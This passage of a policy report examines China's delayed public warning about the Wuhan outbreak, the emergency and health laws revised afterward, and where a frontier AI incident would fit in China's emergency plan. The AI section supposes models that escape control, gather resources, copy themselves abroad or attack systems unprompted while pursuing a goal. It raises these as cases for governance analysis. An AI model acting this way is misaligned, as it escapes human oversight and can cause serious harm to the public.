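That search could hardly have found human transmission, because if investigators count only people who visited the market, every case will have a link to it and the market will look like the only source. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of an international inquiry by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, cites two later studies that traced only 55 to 66 percent of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the market. Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, told a Hong Kong newspaper on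 January 6 that there was no evidence of human transmission. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill before the second team left.

Cases outside Wuhan also went unrecorded at first. In Shenzhen, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung used his own test kits to confirm on January 12 that six members of a family of seven had the virus. He said he told CDC offices at every level, including Beijing. The China CDC's internal figures did not include the family, and officials recorded the cases only on January 19.

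### Six days of private mobilization

On January 13, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveler from Wuhan. Officials in Wuhan and Hubei could not filter that report. The next day, Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials to pass on instructions from Xi Jinping, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan.

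According to a leaked memo of the meeting, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003 and said it was likely to become a major public health event. The memo said that clusters of cases suggested human-to-human transmission was possible, and that the approaching Lunar New Year, when many millions of people travel, raised the risk. It told every locality to prepare for a pandemic and directed Hubei to check temperatures at airports and stations and reduce large gatherings.

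The China CDC began its highest-level internal response on January 15 and assigned its leaders to 14 working groups. The National Health Commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff, and marked them "not for public disclosure". It also eased the criteria for confirming a case and distributed test kits. Confirmed cases in Wuhan then rose by 4, 17 and 136 on successive days.

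So a national agency was at the highest level of its own response scale, but the public had received no matching alert. One chapter of *Wuhan*, Yang's 2024 book on the outbreak, is titled "Conducting Public Health Emergency Response in Stealth". On January 15, the China CDC put Li Qun in charge of emergency plans for the response. The same day, he told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. Wuhan's health commission posted nearly the same assessment that day but added that it could not rule out limited transmission.

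On January 18, four days after Hubei received an instruction to cut down on gatherings, more than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighborhood held their yearly potluck banquet. Mayor Zhou Xianwang later explained that the city had let it go ahead because it judged that transmission between people was limited. The instruction should have stopped the banquet, but it is unclear whether the province failed to pass it on or the city ignored it.

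A third group of national experts, led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his role in fighting SARS, arrived that evening. They visited a hospital and the city's CDC on January 19 and briefed the State Council the next morning. The system then moved quickly. In the late afternoon of January 20, Zhong publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission and infections among medical staff. At 7:27 p.m. Xinhua reported Xi's instruction to make controlling the epidemic a priority. The National Health Commission classified the disease as notifiable, which gave officials powers to isolate patients and seal off areas, and Wuhan set up a command headquarters under its mayor.

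That headquarters issued its first order at 2 a.m. on January 23. The order stopped public transport and barred residents from leaving the city without a special reason, both from 10 a.m. That day, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Hunan became the first provinces to start a Level I response, ahead of Hubei.

### Whether the law kept the mayor silent

In a state television interview in late January, Zhou cited the infectious diseases law to defend the city's silence, saying, "As a local government official, I could disclose information only after being authorized."

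Under Article 38 of that law, in the 2004 version then in force, the national health department was responsible for announcing outbreaks of infectious disease to the public, and could authorize provincial health departments to announce outbreaks in their own territory. The article gave no such role to a city or its mayor, so Zhou described the rule fairly accurately. The article also required announcements to be timely and accurate, which put the duty to inform the public on the National Health Commission, which had known of the outbreak since December 31.

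But a second law, the Emergency Response Law of 2007, required the government responsible for an emergency to release accurate information promptly (Changhao 2024, *June 2024*). A mayor could have read that as an instruction to speak. In law, a specific rule usually prevails over a general one, which favors Zhou, although a lawyer could answer that the new pneumonia did not become a notifiable disease until January 20. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, wrote after the 2024 revision that local governments had struggled early in the outbreak to decide which law applied, and that people had argued over who should release information.

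However, Zhou's defense explains less than he claimed. The city's health commission published case numbers from December 31 onward. If those bulletins needed no permission, the city was free to publish more. Even if the city had permission, Article 38 only governs who may announce an epidemic, so it does not explain why the bulletins said there was no clear evidence of human transmission while medical workers were falling ill.

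Article 38 was also unrelated to most of what went wrong in the city. It did not require hospitals to send their reports by email or police to reprimand doctors. The city could have discouraged the banquet without announcing an epidemic, and Zhou gave a different reason for allowing it. The law supports him only on the narrow point that he could not formally declare an outbreak on his own. It is unclear whether Wuhan ever asked for authorization and, if it did, what answer it received.

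### Local concealment, central delay or waiting

One explanation of the failure is that officials in Wuhan and Hubei hid the outbreak for the usual reasons local officials hide bad news. The strongest evidence is the treatment of doctors and a case count that stopped rising during two political meetings. Central leaders acted as if they accepted this explanation. In February the Party removed the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan and the two top officials of the provincial health commission.

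Several facts complicate the explanation that local officials kept the outbreak from Beijing. The city alerted Beijing and published a statement within two days of organizing its first investigation. National experts were in Wuhan from the start of January with the authority to ask questions, and they repeated the city's reassurances. The Associated Press could not determine whether local officials failed to report cases between January 5 and 17 or national officials failed to record them. The case of the family in Shenzhen suggests that national officials failed to record them, because Yuen says he told Beijing about it directly. The case count began to rise on the day the provincial congress ended, but this was also three days after Beijing decided to look harder for cases, so either could explain the rise.

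The case for central delay rests mainly on the teleconference. By January 14 the country's top health official thought a pandemic was possible, but officials did not warn the public for another six days. The Associated Press reports that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in that period. Xi may have been paying attention even earlier. In a speech the Party published in mid-February, he said he had made demands about controlling the outbreak at a meeting of the top leadership on January 7, 13 days before the public warning. He presumably meant this to show early leadership, but it also implies that the highest level of the Party already knew of the problem.

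The Chinese government says it acted openly and promptly. It says it began regular briefings to the World Health Organization on January 3, and a foreign ministry spokesman called allegations of a cover-up groundless. The National Health Commission told Associated Press that it had called the teleconference because of the Thai case and the coming holiday travel. These statements address complaints about what China told other governments better than complaints about what it told Wuhan's residents, and they are hard to reconcile with instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

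Outside experts offer a better defense of the delay. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, thought six days was reasonable and the private measures were correct. The epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling warned that health officials who raise the alarm too early lose credibility. On January 14, officials in Beijing still considered human transmission only a possibility, and they announced it one day after Zhong's team had checked in person. This is a fair argument against declaring transmission proven, but a weaker one against telling people that officials were worried or canceling a banquet. Even if the six days were inexcusable, they were only a quarter of the 24 days between Zhang Jixian's report and Zhong's announcement.

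The remaining explanation is that the system left each level of government waiting for another. Local officials looked to Beijing for permission to speak and for signs of how seriously to take the disease. The *People's Daily*, which they read for such signs, did not mention the epidemic until January 21, and the lack of coverage reassured them. Officials in Beijing relied on Wuhan to report cases and relaxed when they saw none. "The CDC acted sluggishly, assuming all was fine," an unnamed state health expert told the Associated Press.

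Yang's book is closest to this view, though it does not leave out fear or politics. Ran's *Wuhan*, a review for *The China Quarterly*, summarizes the book's core argument as being that political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive biases together blocked the flow of information. Kirkus Reviews' *Wuhan* highlights Yang's point that the Chinese government is less monolithic than people usually assume. If so, a hospital, a city and a ministry could each know something different on a given date, and it is a mistake to ask what "China" knew.

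Waiting explains more of the facts than either of the other accounts. It fits the mayor's complaint about authorization and the experts' finding only what their definition allowed. It also explains why a case in Thailand had such a large effect, because that report came from outside the chain and ended the wait. Concealment in Wuhan would also explain that effect, but not the lost cases in Shenzhen.

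The decisions to rebuke Ai and reprimand Li were discretionary and, as far as anyone knows, local. Officials in Beijing chose to issue the January 3 directive and to maintain secrecy after January 14. An explanation based only on the system's design would understate the responsibility of the people who made these choices. Most plausibly, the design made some delay likely, and deliberate decisions at both levels prolonged it.

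The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that both local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully, according to The Week's report on its interim findings, *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The Panel's final report praised the clinicians who spotted the cluster and stressed the uncertainty at the time. It argued that authorities should assume a new respiratory disease spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. The Panel aimed this mainly at the World Health Organization's advice to other countries, but the same rule would have removed the main reason for waiting in Wuhan. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Panel's companion volume, adds that Wuhan placed few restrictions on movement before January 23, while people were traveling widely in China and abroad.

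### What earlier action might have prevented

Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated the effect of the delay in a 2020 *Nature* study. They divided China's measures into three groups: restrictions on travel between cities, early detection and isolation of cases, and limits on contact between people. They simulated the epidemic with all the measures starting earlier or later than they actually did. The percentages and multiples below come from the University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020). The case numbers for the alternative dates apply these to the study's estimate of 114,325 cases by the end of February.

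| When the measures start | Effect on cases | Cases by the end of February |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer | About 5,700 |
| 2 weeks earlier | 86% fewer | About 16,000 |
| 1 week earlier | 66% fewer | About 39,000 |
| As they did | | 114,325 |
| 1 week later | 3 times as many | About 343,000 |
| 2 weeks later | 7 times as many | About 800,000 |
| 3 weeks later | 18 times as many | About 2.1 million |

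Cases grow almost exponentially with delay, roughly tripling each week, or doubling about every five days. The silence after the teleconference lasted six days, and at that rate, starting all the measures six days earlier would have prevented around 60 percent of the cases.

The model sorts the people in each city into four groups (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed) and moves them between groups day by day. Lai's team estimated travel and contact from mobile phone data, and used the time between first symptoms and confirmation of a case to estimate how quickly China isolated patients. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* identifies two important assumptions. The model treats detected patients as perfectly isolated, which probably exaggerates the benefit of detection. Its total also implies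 that China found more than half of all infections, so the real epidemic may have been much larger. The percentages are therefore more useful than the case numbers.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, the epidemiologist Rowland Kao noted that phone data may represent older people poorly, although they were the most at risk. His colleague Mark Woolhouse objected to the policy conclusion, arguing that earlier intervention is always better only if the sole aim is to keep the first wave small. He said a fuller analysis would include the social and economic costs.

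Other models also estimate that delay increased infections, but they differ on how much. A study described in *China's Fight Against COVID-19* found that five more days of delay would have tripled the size of the epidemic. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites an unpublished estimate that earlier social distancing could have prevented up to 98.9 percent of infections by February 23. The same review also cites a comparison of observed case counts. Chinese cities that introduced a broad set of controls before their first confirmed case had 37 percent fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited, although the cities that acted early may have differed in other ways.

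None of these figures measures the effect of a warning alone. Lai's simulations change the timing of the whole package of measures, including the isolation of patients and drastic limits on contact, and a public statement on January 14 would have achieved only part of their effect. Some people would have stayed at home or worn masks, but others might have left Wuhan sooner, as people tend to do when they expect a city to close.

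The 66 percent estimate, for a lockdown one week earlier, is the most realistic of the three because of what officials could have known on each date. On January 2, three weeks before the lockdown, China had no test for the virus and would not have one until about January 10, so nobody could have detected and isolated cases as well as in the model. On January 9, two weeks before, state media announced a new coronavirus, but the official count showed no spread. A government would have needed something like the Panel's precautionary rule to shut down a city of 11 million on that evidence. By January 16, one week before, the central government had the test, the warning signs and a plan, and Ma had told the provinces two days earlier to prepare for a pandemic.

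## What the law changed after Wuhan, and what it left alone

By mid-January 2020, officials in Beijing had a test for the virus and a plan, but they had not warned the public. In February, while Wuhan was under lockdown, Xi Jinping gave the official explanation of what had gone wrong. According to Yang, Xi conceded that some localities had responded in confusion, and told officials to shore up weak links and plug loopholes. Yang argues that this drew attention to technical repairs and away from the political pressure on officials to keep things stable.

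Fixes to reporting and warning came slowly. The Standing Committee banned eating wild land animals on February 24, 2020, a month after the lockdown began, but took more than four years to finish the first of three laws that were more important.

| Law | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised) | June 28, 2024 | November 1, 2024 |
| Infectious diseases law (revised) | April 30, 2025 | September 1, 2025 |
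| Public Health Emergency Response Law (new) | September 12, 2025 | November 1, 2025 |

### The general law before and after

The law in force during the Wuhan outbreak was the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Changhao Wei, 2024) presents the text that replaced it alongside the two earlier drafts.

| | 2007 law | 2024 law |
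|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | One level up, or higher when necessary (Article 7) | The same, plus direct network or automatic reporting where conditions permit (Article 17); departments also report to the department above (Article 61) |
| Suppressing reports | No late, false, concealed or omitted reports (Article 39) | Also no telling others to delay, lie or conceal, and no obstructing their reports (Article 61) |
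| Complaints about officials | No provision | Anyone may complain; the authorities must investigate and protect the complainant's identity (Article 9) |
| Power to warn | County governments and above, within limits set by other laws (Article 43) | The same, with a list of what an alert must contain (Article 64) |
| Orders from a command headquarters | Legal force not specified | Same force as orders of the government that created it, which is liable for them (Article 20) |
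| Fines for organizations | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (Article 64) | The same, but up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases (Article 96) |
| News coverage | Governments manage coverage of forecasts during an alert (Article 44) | That rule remains (Article 66); governments must also guide and support the media, whose reports must be timely, accurate, objective and impartial (Article 8) |

The law already allowed skip-level reporting in 2007, so a legal barrier to it does not explain what happened in Wuhan. The ban on obstruction is a more useful change. Under the old wording, a hospital director who told a doctor to wait could argue that he had not sent a false report himself, but Article 61 now covers his conduct directly.

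The new law also changed the rules on speaking to the public. The 2007 law required the government in charge of a response to publish "uniform" information. Article 7 of the new law gives this duty to "relevant" governments and departments and drops the word "uniform", which leaves room for more than one official source. The new law also bans spreading false information only when it is done "deliberately" (故意), a condition missing from the old ban. This adds only limited protection for honest mistakes, because the old law's penalties already applied only to people who invented a falsehood or knew they were spreading one.

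The power to issue warnings and the weakest part of the penalties barely changed. Officials who hide an emergency still face discipline under this law only if the concealment had consequences.

### What the drafts contained

The State Council's 2021 draft and the legislature's second draft of 2023 both gave people the right to complain about local officials to a higher-level government. Under the final law, they may complain to "relevant" governments and departments, with no level specified. A resident who thinks the city is hiding an outbreak can still write to the province, but the law doesn't explicitly give him the right to do so. The drafts covered complaints only about local bodies, whereas Article 9 of the final law covers anyone who neglects emergency duties, which in principle includes a national ministry.

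Lawmakers also removed a clause, found in both drafts, that applied the secrecy rules to emergency information that counted as a state secret or a "work secret" (工作秘密). The removal probably changes little, because the state secrets law applies whether or not another law mentions it, and Beijing could still mark its instructions as not for public disclosure.

The 2021 draft would have fined organizations at least 1 million yuan for serious failures to prevent or respond to an emergency. By 2023, 1 million yuan had become the maximum fine.

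A late addition to the law requires disciplinary bodies to consider fault and circumstances when they judge officials' mistakes. Some lawmakers, departments and local governments wanted punishment to reflect the urgent conditions in which officials work, to encourage officials to act on their own judgment. The provision should help a mayor who orders an evacuation too early, but it may equally help one who waited because experts had told him not to worry.

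### The health laws of 2025

In October 2023 Wang Hesheng, the head of the national disease control agency, told the National People's Congress Standing Committee that Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in the existing law on monitoring and early warning. Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) describes faster reporting as a goal of the revised infectious diseases law, although China already had the world's largest direct-reporting network.

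Wei (2025) explains that under the old version of the law, a new disease did not trigger the law's measures until the authorities had officially classified it. The revision covers sudden outbreaks of unknown cause from the start. Under Article 45, hospitals and their staff must enter such an outbreak in the online system within two hours. The National People's Congress Standing Committee set the same limit for health emergencies generally in Article 30 of the new emergency law and extended it to testing laboratories, which report to their local disease control center.

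Under both laws, a person or organization that reports an outbreak or emergency bears no legal liability if an investigation finds none. Neither clause requires the person to show good faith, though deliberate fabrication remains punishable. The revised infectious diseases law also promises rewards to those who promptly report a new disease. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) listed protection for people who report risks among the aims of the emergency law's second draft. But a doctor whose report is correct but embarrasses her hospital has less protection than these clauses suggest, because neither law expressly forbids the hospital to pass her over for promotion afterward.

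Both laws forbid anyone to interfere with a report. The health emergency law is stricter with officials who break this rule, because Article 56 allows discipline for concealing a health emergency even if the concealment caused no harm. City officials who hid a cluster of cases that later died out could therefore escape punishment under the general law but not under the health emergency law.

The larger change is in who may speak. In the infectious diseases law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee gave a role to disease control *centers*, which are technical bodies of doctors and scientists, and another to disease control *departments*, the government agencies above them. It kept the power to issue the formal warning with governments.

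| Message to the public | Who issues it | Basis in the infectious diseases law |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk tip (健康风险提示) | A disease control center | Article 53 |
| Name and spread of a disease, with confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths | The disease control department, from the county level up | Article 57 |
| Warning (预警) | The government, from the county level up | Article 53 |

A center can therefore issue tips to the public about a risk, and the law does not require it to ask the government first. The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration's July 2025 trial measures on outbreak warnings describe these tips as a way to help people understand a disease and take suitable precautions. A warning takes longer because the center recommends it, the health and disease control departments have experts review the recommendation, and the government then decides whether to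 issue it.

According to Wei, the infectious diseases law used to let only national and provincial authorities issue warnings or publish outbreak data. Lawmakers removed that restriction in 2025. This made the warning power in Article 64 of the general law much more useful to cities, even though the article had hardly changed in 2024.

Wei pointed out that the revised infectious diseases law refers officials to the emergency laws when a major epidemic becomes a health emergency, while the draft emergency law referred them back to the infectious diseases law for major epidemics. He hoped the next draft would resolve this circularity, but Article 2 of the adopted emergency law still defers to the infectious diseases law. This causes no problem for warnings, because both laws give the decision to issue them to the same governments.

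### Wuhan under the current rules

If the same patients arrived at the same hospitals today, and officials had the same fears and ambitions as in 2019, the response would improve most in the first few days. On December 27, Zhang Jixian and her hospital would have two hours to enter the family cluster in the national system. Wuhan's disease control center would then have two hours to verify the report and pass it on. The genomics company that found a new coronavirus would have two hours to report it to its local disease control center, and if that was in another city, nobody in Wuhan could hold the report back.

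Under the new deadlines, Beijing should therefore know by that night. In 2019, Yang writes, the head of the China CDC, George Gao, first heard of the outbreak through social media on December 30, and the city alerted Beijing on December 31. The new deadlines could have saved most of the four days it took to alert Beijing, out of the 24 that passed before officials confirmed human-to-human transmission.

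This assumes that hospitals obey. In 2019 they already had an online reporting system, but they waited for approval before using it. Requiring such approval may now count as illegal interference, but Article 46 of the infectious diseases law also requires hospitals to check the quality of their reports. A director who wants a committee to review an unusual case before anyone reports it can call the review quality control.

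Article 44 might do more, because it calls for systems that automatically collect diagnoses and test results from hospitals. These systems would not need a supervisor's permission to collect the data, just like the air monitors that showed pollution readings had been too low for years. But they should work best for diseases that already have a test, and the new virus had none in December 2019.

The new laws would treat Ai Fen and Li Wenliang differently. If Ai filed her laboratory result as a report, the law would excuse her for naming SARS when the virus was a relative of it, assuming the excuse covers a mistaken diagnosis as well as a false alarm. Li would get no such protection, because he sent his message to classmates and not to the authorities. He would not have broken the ban on deliberate falsehoods, but a doctor in his position could easily be reprimanded again. The police used the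 law on public security penalties, and all three new laws leave such penalties in place.

It is harder to predict whether the revised law would prevent another stalled case count like the one in January. Article 57 requires officials to publish suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so they would find it harder to defend reporting the same total of 41 for days. But national experts would still define what counts as a suspected case. If they again limited the definition to severe pneumonia in people who had visited the market, the published figures would leave out the same patients.

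Under the revised law, Mayor Zhou Xianwang would lose his best legal argument. The city's disease control department would have to publish the outbreak data itself, and the city could issue a warning while informing the province, without waiting for an answer. It is doubtful that he would have used that power, because he also said the city had thought transmission was limited. The city's disease control center could have issued a risk tip on its own, but the government funds it, and the ban on interference protects reports, not tips. Experts who are allowed to speak can also be wrong, as when a China CDC official played down the danger on television on January 15.

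The six days of secrecy that followed the January 14 teleconference would now be somewhat harder to repeat. Under Article 38 of the emergency law, once a center finds that a health emergency has occurred, it must recommend a response, and the government must start one immediately and announce it to the public. A government could no longer lawfully mobilize in private after such a finding. It could still do so earlier by describing the emergency as only possible, because Article 35 then requires only a prompt decision on whether to issue a warning, and the government may decide not to. An internal response by the China CDC, like the one it began on January 15, does not appear to require an announcement.

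Article 65 of the infectious diseases law now lets local governments use the strictest class of control measures against an unexplained disease before anyone has classified it, though higher authorities can correct that decision. Wei notes that the State Council used to make it. Under the current law, a cautious district would also have had a stronger legal basis for stopping the potluck banquet on January 18. Under Article 66, the State Council still decides whether to seal off a city the size of Wuhan.

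### Clearer duties or tighter control

The drafters mainly argued that officials failed partly because the rules were incomplete. In December 2021 the justice minister, Tang Yijun, told the National People's Congress Standing Committee that flaws in the system for reporting and releasing information had made both slower and less accurate. He said the revision would let reports go directly to higher authorities and would set up a system for informing the public and handling the press. Cao adds that Article 2 now settles which law comes first in an epidemic, and that confidential complaints should let people report misconduct without fear. He also cautions that the law's effect depends on whether governments and the public carry it out.

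The argument about precedence is sound. Cao's claim that Article 7 settles who releases information is weaker, because "relevant governments and departments" could mean almost any government or department. Only the infectious diseases law settled that question for outbreaks.

Critics quoted in Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) see a different trend. Katja Drinhausen of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the new law "further monopolises state control over information flows", and Jemimah Steinfeld, who heads Index on Censorship, said it made the terms for journalists even more prescriptive. To show why this matters, Reuters cited two cases. Official news of a 2023 hospital fire that killed 29 people in Beijing took eight hours to appear, and in March 2024 people blocked and shoved state television reporters at the site of an explosion near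 the capital.

The Reuters report makes the law look somewhat harsher on the press than it is. It says government departments supervise public opinion, but the Chinese text of Article 8 gives the supervising role to the media and requires governments to support them. The report also describes higher penalties for "authorities", which is misleading because the larger fines fall on companies and other organizations. The critics still have a good point about the requirement that coverage be accurate and objective, because officials will usually judge whether it is. Officials must also correct "incomplete" information, and early news of a disaster is nearly always incomplete.

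Changhao Wei welcomed the stronger requirement that emergency measures be proportionate, but questioned whether officials would follow it in a real emergency, given what they did during the pandemic. Yang's history supports that caution. In July 2019 the National Health Commission held a national exercise in which officials rehearsed reporting and public communication for an imported infectious disease. Five months later, reporting failed in a real outbreak. Yang thinks the later reforms have strengthened the system's capacity, but that the same political dynamics still constrain it.

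Together, the texts support the drafters' view of reporting and the critics' view of public warnings. Officials who receive bad news now have clear instructions to pass it on and little discretion not to, but they still have plenty of discretion over whether to tell the public. The gains are also uneven across types of emergency. A doctor who reports a suspicious illness has a two-hour deadline and a legal excuse if she is wrong, and the local disease control center can speak to the public. An engineer who reports a cracked dam falls under the general law, which provides neither the deadline nor the excuse.

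These rules don't guarantee compliance. Officials in Zhengzhou hid flood deaths in 2021, when concealment was already illegal under the 2007 law. A real test of the health laws would be an outbreak like Wuhan's, with an unidentified illness and a local government that would prefer to wait. The most telling facts would be when the first doctor filed a report, whether the disease control center spoke before the government did, and how the hospital treated that doctor afterward.

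## Where a frontier AI incident would fit in the system

The Overall Plan mentions artificial intelligence only once, in section 3.2.1, which directs local authorities and departments to monitor 22 items for early signs of an emergency. "AI safety" (人工智能安全) is the last item, after earthquakes, crowd movements, plant pests, financial anomalies and network data security. AI does not appear among the examples of emergencies in section 1.3. The closest examples are the cyber, data and information security incidents that the CAC coordinates.

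Officials must therefore watch for trouble with AI, but the plan does not assign it to a category of emergency. A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI models causes serious harm or shows that it soon could. It could still count as an emergency, because the plan's examples are not exhaustive. But officials would have to choose a category during the event, and that choice determines which agency leads and which thresholds apply.

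### What one item on a list implies

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, infer a great deal from the phrase. They take AI's place beside earthquakes and infectious diseases to mean that Chinese authorities have in mind catastrophes worse than ordinary software failures.

The list is weak evidence for that. It also includes traffic conditions and plant pests, so an item's presence shows only that somebody should be collecting information about it. Zhang and colleagues describe the list as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", but in the Chinese text this phrase (群测群防) refers to a method in which ordinary residents watch for hazards alongside professionals. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was more cautious in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It took the item as a sign that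 AI was entering emergency planning, but noted that detailed measures for the most advanced models had not yet appeared.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues set a fairly low bar for a catastrophe of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A workplace accident in China reaches the top grade at 30 deaths. Their claim requires only that officials think AI could do as much harm as a very bad mine explosion. Their examples are much worse, though. One is an AI model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and the other is a model that escapes its creators' control and gathers resources for itself.

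Leaders' statements are better evidence than the list. On February 28, 2025, three days after Xinhua published the plan, the Politburo (the Party's top 24 officials) held a study session on public security. According to Concordia AI, the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. At another session that April, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, as Zhang and colleagues note. In September 2026 he said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

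Chinese officials focus on different AI dangers. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the threats he listed were political rumors, automated hacking, espionage, data leaks, foreign technology restrictions and changes in warfare, none of which requires an AI system to escape human control.

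TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, goes further in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warning that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its development may outrun human foresight and control. The framework also calls for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in TC260's work.

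The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has put less emphasis on this danger. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The rating predates TC260's warning about self-improvement, so it may no longer reflect official thinking.

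Zhang and colleagues are therefore probably right that Chinese authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously, although the Overall Plan alone does not show it. Even if its drafters had a catastrophe in mind, the plan would be of limited help in one because it names no lead agency for AI and sets no threshold.

### Which agency would lead

The plan sorts emergencies mainly by the harm they do, and the same AI model could cause several kinds of emergency. The table applies the plan's categories to four invented cases.

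| Incident | Category in the plan | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system breaks into hospital networks and shuts them down | Accident (cybersecurity) | CAC |
| A gang uses AI to imitate relatives' voices and steal savings | Social safety (crime) | Ministry of Public Security |
| People fall ill from a pathogen that someone designed with AI help | Public health | National Health Commission |
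| AI trading programs set off a market crash | Social safety (finance) | No financial regulator named; the police on a literal reading |

The response to the first case depends on whether a person ordered the attack. If so, it is also a crime, and the police would want to find the attacker. But TC260 also describes a case in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and attacks a computer system without being told to. There may then be no criminal to arrest, and the main work would be to stop the agent and repair the damage, which fits the CAC's role much better than that of the police.

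In the third case, hospitals would see the illness first and would have two hours to report it under the health laws of 2025. The patients' symptoms would not show that AI had been involved. The evidence might be in the records of an AI company, which ordinarily deals with the CAC and has no place in the disease reporting system. The health authorities would lead the response to the outbreak, while the CAC might be better placed to keep the model from helping someone make a second pathogen. If someone released the pathogen on purpose, the police would also have a large role.

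The plan leaves unclear who would lead the response to the market crash. Financial shocks count as social safety emergencies, which the police coordinate, but the police seem poorly suited to stabilizing share prices. The financial regulators would presumably lead, though this is an inference from their expertise. The plan leaves detailed duties to specialized plans, so a financial plan could settle the question.

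If an AI model copied itself onto servers abroad but had not yet harmed anyone, the nearest category would be a cybersecurity or information security incident, which again points to the CAC. The CAC has also taken the lead on AI policy documents. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance and with help from the CAC's technical center. The CAC is therefore the most likely default for an incident that fits no other category.

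Even so, the CAC would only coordinate, and the province would in principle command the response to a major AI incident. Beijing could put the CAC, the police and the health authorities under one national headquarters, but it would first have to recognize that the problems each was handling had the same cause.

### How the cyber and AI grades work

The closest official grades for an AI incident are those for cyber incidents. The CAC's national cyber incident plan, as issued in 2017, uses the usual four grades and defines them mostly in words rather than numbers. An incident is especially major if it paralyzes important systems over a wide area and leaves them unable to do their work, or if the loss or theft of state secrets or key data poses an especially serious threat to national security and social stability. The lower grades cover milder versions of the same harms.

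These grades would cover the attack on the hospital networks reasonably well, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. They would be of little use in grading the pathogen, which damages no computer system.

TC260 wrote a more specific guide for generative AI services, the kind that produce text, images or other content. It published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide has ten categories of incident, which TC260 took from an existing national standard on cyber incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* sorts its contents into three broader types:

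- content incidents, in which a service produces illegal or harmful material, including instructions for hacking
- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the deliberate corruption of training data
- attacks on the service itself, including tampering with the model

The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, with the same names as the statutory grades. It assesses severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second. Censors and data regulators have dealt with these kinds of harm for years.

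The guide also recommends that companies set up a response team, run drills, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. When an incident happens, the company should classify it, contain the harm (if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model), and notify regulators. Concordia AI thinks these routines could later help with more dangerous incidents, but notes that the guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous kinds of misuse.

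The focus on services leaves out a large part of frontier AI. A company may run its most capable model internally for months before offering anything to the public. Chinese legal and industry experts, including a DeepSeek employee, wrote in *Science* that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open release of models. According to Concordia AI, they suggested treating frontier models more cautiously. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory, the company could still use the guide's procedures, but TC260 did not design them for that situation.

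### Which texts are binding

The documents that discuss AI incidents in the most detail have the least legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Binding law | General duties to report, respond and warn |
| Overall Plan | Binding instruction to Party committees and governments | Monitoring of AI safety; coordinating bodies |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025) | Binding law, but no new duties for AI developers | State support for AI risk monitoring and oversight |
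| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding regulation | Security assessment before release for services that could sway or mobilize the public |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Mechanisms for rapid response by service providers |
| TC260's incident guide (2025) | Guidance | Incident categories, severity levels and company procedures |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Risk grading and safety measures |

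Guidance can still affect what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory but that regulators can use it to judge companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). An AI company that ignored TC260's guide would therefore take a risk with its regulator even if it broke no law. Local officials have less reason to worry about the guide, because it is mainly for companies. Disciplining them for misgrading an AI incident would be harder under a voluntary technical document than under a State Council regulation with death-toll thresholds.

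### Risk grades in Framework 3.0

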